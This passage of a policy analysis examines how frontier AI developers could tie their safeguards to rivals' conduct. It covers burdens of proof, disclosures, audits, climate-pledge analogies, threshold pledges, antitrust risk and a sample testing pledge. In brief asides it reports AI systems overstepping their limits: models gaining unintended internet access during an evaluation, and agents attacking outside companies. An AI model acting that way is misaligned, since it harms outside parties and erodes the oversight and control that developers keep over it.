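Under both clauses, the dangerous mistake is wrongly concluding that a rival is careless, because it lets the firm have weaker safeguards than the rival's conduct justifies. Missing a real lapse costs the firm money but leaves the public better protected. Both clauses are therefore safer if the burden of proof falls on anyone who says a rival is careless.

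The word "all" makes Anthropic's standard harder to meet. If three rivals are all careful, and the firm has an independent 40% chance of proving this for each one, as under the demanding standard above, its chance of proving it for all three is only about 6%. Under the loose standard, where the chance for each rival is 90%, the chance for all three is about 73%.

Anthropic needs strong evidence that its rivals are being careful before their care can force it to delay, but it sets no comparable standard for citing their carelessness as a reason to go ahead. Its risk reports sometimes have to include a comparison with competitors, which covers only "what we know" about them.

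A loose standard in an upward clause also has a drawback. In the example, the firm would have to match a rival it had wrongly judged to be careful on 15 occasions, and few companies would accept that for an expensive safeguard. One compromise is to presume that a rival is careful once an agreed outside body has checked it.

### What companies disclose about themselves

Most evidence about a company's safeguards comes from the company itself. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what protections it has. OpenAI promises to publish its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and, for models above the High threshold, information about safeguards, though it may summarise or redact all of these. A rival can learn from such disclosures which safeguards a company claims to have, but often not how well they work.

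Anthropic's risk reports reveal more about what happens inside the company. The February 2026 report has sections on how Anthropic monitors internal use of its coding tool, checks proposed code changes and protects model weights. The company withheld one appendix from the public.

The August 2026 report disclosed a failure that outsiders would have struggled to find. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone testing Anthropic's public products during those months could have found the filters working and wrongly concluded that they covered everything.

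Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards. In a commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A rival reading Anthropic's publications had little chance of spotting a problem that Anthropic had missed in its own tests.

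Relying on disclosures like these also gives companies a reason to hide failures, because admitting one gives rivals the evidence they need to invoke a downward clause. OpenAI, for example, could rigorously confirm a lapse most easily at the company that was most honest about it. A clause could reduce this problem by ignoring any lapse that a company reports itself and fixes within a set time.

### What outsiders can check

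Outside testers can measure how well a released model resists misuse. GovAI notes that developers have sometimes worked together on evaluations, such as a joint exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, which could help them compare their models. But a model's behaviour doesn't reveal every safeguard behind it, especially those a company applies before release.

Independent reviewers can examine a company's reasoning and publish their judgement, so rivals don't have to rely on the company's account alone. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It published one review of the section as it first received it and another covering the changes it expected in the public version.

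Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and its redactions prevent readers from assessing the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but Mowshowitz reports that it had not done so for the August report. In a full review, the reviewers see a nearly unredacted copy and publish their judgement without revealing confidential details. Their judgement would often be enough for a conditional pledge, because a rival needs to know only whether a safeguard works.

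Comparative ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's index and Stelling and colleagues' scores, assess many companies on the same criteria. A firm can use them to see which rivals have published a policy or hired independent testers, but not whether a rival's internal monitoring covers every training run. OpenAI disclosed this about its own monitoring only after its agents had attacked outside companies.

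Legal disclosures are of limited help. The document OpenAI publishes to comply with California's law and the EU's code lists protections for unreleased model weights, including encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person. A rival can't tell from this list whether the protections would stop a foreign intelligence service.

According to Williams and Freund, regulators receive more detail in California's quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and in safety and security reports under the EU code. If rivals can't read these reports, they can't use them to apply a conditional pledge. A regulator could solve this by publicly confirming that a company meets a named standard while keeping the details secret. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord could do the same.

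### Who makes the judgement?

Each company now judges its rivals for itself. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI does not require an outsider to confirm a competitor's lapse. GovAI warns that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate those of competitors, particularly when under commercial pressure.

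Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Executives who want to justify a release by pointing to a rival's carelessness must therefore persuade people who are less involved in the release.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major or minor role. The rule also refers only to risk reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes separate analyses of significantly more capable models, and its policy does not make clear whether an argument about marginal risk in one of these would need the same approval.

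The board and the trust may also have to decide before they hear from anyone independent. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later make this a requirement. Until then, the board and the trust may rely mainly on the staff's account of what competitors are doing.

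### Has any developer used a competitor clause?

There is no public sign that any developer had invoked a clause about competitors by early December 2026. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which would have to announce any reduction under section 4.3. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its protections as significantly stronger.

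Anthropic apparently never used its 2024 footnote either. Using it would have required the company to publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard when it replaced the policy in February 2026. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears most, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

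Anthropic's August risk report is harder to classify. Mowshowitz reports that it covers both absolute and marginal risk, but a company can discuss marginal risk without relying on it. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Because the rating was still low, Anthropic had little need to justify the risk by pointing to competitors.

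Less formal comparisons could already have influenced decisions without a public record. OpenAI's advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and a company with a test like Meta's could classify a model as less dangerous because a rival's model already exists. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has promised to announce when a comparison changes the outcome.

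## Can the anchors be combined?

A developer can combine anchors. Anthropic already combines two, since it keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do and promises to do more if they prove careful. Governments tried the same design in climate policy, where they kept their minimum promises but never moved up to the higher ones.

### A minimum and an offer of more

In March 2007 the European Union's leaders committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30% cut if other developed countries made comparable ones and the more advanced developing countries contributed according to their means.

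Australia made a three-tier pledge on its 2020 emissions. It promised unconditionally to cut them to 5% below the 2000 level. It would go up to 15% if major developing economies agreed to restrain emissions substantially and advanced economies took on targets comparable to its own. It would go to 25% if the world agreed on a deal strong enough to hold greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million.

The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 produced a list of voluntary pledges and no binding treaty. In May 2010 the European Commission concluded that other countries had not met the conditions for 30%. The recession had made every target cheaper, and the Commission now put the cost of a 30% cut at €81 billion a year, only €11 billion more than its original estimate for 20%. But Poland and some other members opposed going further, and the EU stayed at 20%. That minimum was not very demanding, since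 the EU's emissions were already about a quarter below the 1990 level by 2019.

Australia's Climate Change Authority, an official advisory body, concluded in 2014 that other countries had done enough to justify going beyond 5%. It recommended 15%, plus four percentage points from credits Australia had earned under an earlier treaty. The government kept the target at 5%.

Both offers had conditions that nobody could apply mechanically. "Comparable" had no number attached, and the government that would have to pay for the higher target also decided whether other countries had met the condition. The offers were also too small to change other countries' behaviour. The EU's extra ten points came to roughly 1% of world emissions, which gave China and the United States little reason to adopt an expensive policy. A leading AI developer has more leverage because it is one of a handful of firms. But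 Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also depends on its own judgment, since Anthropic decides whether the evidence about them is strong enough.

### Promises that start when enough others join

A threshold pledge takes effect only once a set number of parties have joined, so nobody has to act alone. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty depended on Russia, which ratified it in 2004. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but still hasn't taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and any one of them can block it.

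The five-developer example from the start illustrates the choice of threshold. Adopting the safeguard costs a firm 10 units, and each adoption saves every one of the five firms 4 units. If n firms adopt it, each adopter gains 4n − 10 and each of the others gains 4n. The last column of the table is based on each firm having an independent 80% chance of being willing to sign.

| Signatures required | Gain for each signatory | Gain for each firm outside | Chance that the pledge starts |
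|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 94% |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 74% |
| 5 | 10 | No firm outside | 33% |

With a threshold of three, no signatory wants to leave, because the pledge would collapse and it would lose its gain of 2. But a fourth firm has no reason to join, since it gains 12 outside and would gain only 6 inside. The pledge therefore starts easily but stops growing at three firms. With a threshold of five, nobody can free-ride, but one reluctant firm can prevent the pledge from starting.

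Laboratory experiments suggest that thresholds help when missing them leads to large losses. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each and ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a shared account. If a group fell short, its members risked losing all the money they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the chance of that loss was 90%, one in ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. Developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about whether a threshold is worth reaching.

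Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) that most groups avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but almost none did when the amount was uncertain. A pledge has an advantage here because its signatories can choose the threshold and state it exactly.

Other experiments have let people set their own conditions for contributing. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism*, let participants offer to contribute if at least a certain number of others did so. Groups contributed more than when people could only give or refuse. But the experimenters carried out every offer whose condition was met, and nobody does this for AI developers' commitments.

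### A pledge by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, would apply a threshold to individual employees. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer signed the same promise. The proposal does not yet set N or K. Signatories could take leave, refuse to work on anything except safety, or walk out against company policy.

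A website would check each signatory's employment and keep the names secret until the pledge reached its threshold. Until then, it would show only how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Secrecy matters because signatories could lose their jobs, and those on some US visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal has no reliable way to check where people work without alerting their employers. Its author was not in a position to launch it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to.

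Because the threshold applies to every company, the least willing workforce decides whether the walkout happens. The suggested list has seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement about competitive pressure, give a rough idea of the difficulty. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google had signed by the evening of 28 July, but that xAI was missing. If N were 100, those three companies would have met the threshold, but xAI could have blocked everyone. Signing a statement is also much easier than giving up months of work.

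### Agreeing on a level together

A threshold determines when a promise starts, but not how much care it requires. If developers promise only to match one another, any common level keeps the promise, as in the five-firm model. They can avoid this by negotiating the level, for example by agreeing to test new models for 60 days each as long as at least four of the five do. If they all tested for only 20 days, the agreement would lapse. How they negotiate matters too, since groups in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment did best when they bargained over one common minimum.

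Anthropic came close to offering such a deal in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting, though not promising, that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic added that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but it did not propose those rules.

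The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Some signatories had doubts about involving the government. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer that developers first design the tools voluntarily.

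On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The developers would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties could verify it. The legislators did not suggest a speed limit or a length for any pause. They still wanted governments to act, but they expected AI to advance faster than legislation.

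Nine days later, Amodei published his essay proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, without defining "slow". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-level access. This is a rare case of a developer publicly promising to match a more careful rival within hours, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying.

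OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The White House Accord followed at the end of September and included controls and audits but no limit on pace. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training separately. By early December there was no public sign of a jointly negotiated pacing framework. Amodei's second essay proposed principles for legislation, and the list in Mowshowitz's commentary includes a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

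China limits what any agreement among American companies could achieve. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected even a slowdown of that size in September, saying "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### The antitrust obstacle

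Competition law makes a joint promise riskier than separate ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms. But they usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its effects, whatever its purpose. A joint pause looks like such an agreement because the companies promise not to develop or release products.

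The antitrust risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model turns out to be dangerous, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses that risk for each.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
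| Developers sign a contract to pause under set conditions | High, because it resembles a limit on output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | In between, because one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI, given how severe the risks are, but a company would face years of litigation to find out.

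Four paying users of AI services brought such a case on 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one, as evidence that the companies understood the risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

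Conditional pledges fall between those two cases. A developer that publishes a rule for responding to its rivals has not made an agreement with them, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat it as a violation when companies adjust to one another without communicating. But "we will pause if you do" also reads like an offer, and if a rival publicly accepts, a court may treat the exchange as a contract. The safest conditional pledge is one that a firm writes alone and applies to what its rivals do, without asking them for a reply.

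Felstead's cleanest remedy is a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers it the least likely in the near term. Congress could also amend a 1993 law on joint research, which guarantees that courts judge research ventures under the rule of reason and can reduce the damages they face. That law excludes agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. An exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for information about cyber threats would help developers share warnings, but it would not cover a pause.

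Regulators could act sooner. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a specific plan. Neither route would stop private plaintiffs, such as the four users, from suing.

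Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked for more, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration accused them of trying to protect their own position. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint limit on progress would also protect the market leaders from one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed his limit when Anthropic was winning the race. An exemption would be no easier to get in Europe, since the EU stopped granting individual ones in 2004.

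A joint minimum for safeguards would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint limit on speed. American law already applies the rule of reason to standard-setting bodies, and a shared test for misuse filters lets each company release models as fast as it can pass the test.

### A sample pledge

A single developer could combine a floor with promises in both directions. Suppose it normally tests each new model for 60 days before release and names four rivals with comparable models. It might publish these terms:

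- We will never test a model for less than 30 days, whatever our rivals do.
- If the second-shortest testing period among our four rivals rises above 60 days, we will match it, up to 90 days.
- If that period falls below 60 days, we may cut our own testing to match it, but never to less than 30 days.
- We will publish any cut, and the evidence for it, 14 days before it takes effect.
- Every cut ends after 90 days unless the evidence still supports it. A rival that has cut its testing under a similar clause counts at its normal level.
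- An outside auditor must confirm each rival's testing period. A rival whose period nobody can confirm counts as 60 days.

If a is the second-shortest period among the rivals, the developer must test for at least

min(90, max(30, a)) days.

| Rivals' testing periods (days) | Second-shortest | Minimum for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 70, 65, 10 | 65 | 65 |
| 80, 70, unconfirmed, 10 | 60 | 60 |
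| 80, 60, 40, 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 80, 60, 10, 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 150, 140, 120, 10 | 120 | 90 |

In the top row, one careless rival doesn't loosen the pledge, and the developer still has to do more. Under Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, that one rival would have been enough to block the duty to do more.

The expiry date does little to prevent ratcheting down without the rule about rivals that have cut their own testing. If three of the five firms adopted the pledge and all cut to 30 days, each could keep citing the other two adopters to justify its own cut, even after the firms that cut first had returned to 60. The rule prevents this by counting the other two adopters at their normal 60 days.

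Each term has a price.

| Term | Failure it prevents | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 30 days | Testing disappears because most rivals have stopped | Up to 30 days lost to rivals that don't test |
| Second-shortest rival as the anchor | One careless rival sets the standard | No relief when a single rival cuts corners, even a close competitor |
| Upward clause | The developer stays at 60 days while most of the field does more | Up to 30 extra days of testing |
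| Limit of 90 days | Richer rivals impose a delay the developer can't afford, and it abandons the pledge | None, but the public loses any testing beyond 90 days |
| Public notice | The developer weakens its testing quietly | Two weeks' wait, criticism and a warning to competitors |
| Expiry | A temporary cut becomes permanent | New evidence every 90 days and less certainty about release dates |
| Outside confirmation | The developer misjudges rivals in its own favour | Audit fees, and 60 days of testing if careless rivals keep their practices secret |

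The 30-day floor is the most burdensome term in a bad year. If American developers are about three months apart, 30 days is a third of a typical lead. The upward clause is less of a burden than it seems, because it applies only when at least three of the four rivals are also testing for more than 60 days.

A developer could adopt these terms without consulting anyone, which keeps the antitrust risk low. But Felstead warns that exchanging planned release dates may make it easier for competitors to coordinate, so the developer's public notices should describe the cut in testing and leave out the launch date.

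The auditor is the hardest part to arrange, since a developer can't send one into a rival's offices. The developer would have to rely on auditors that its rivals hire, such as those the White House Accord requires, and on the rivals' willingness to let those auditors publish how long each model spent in testing.
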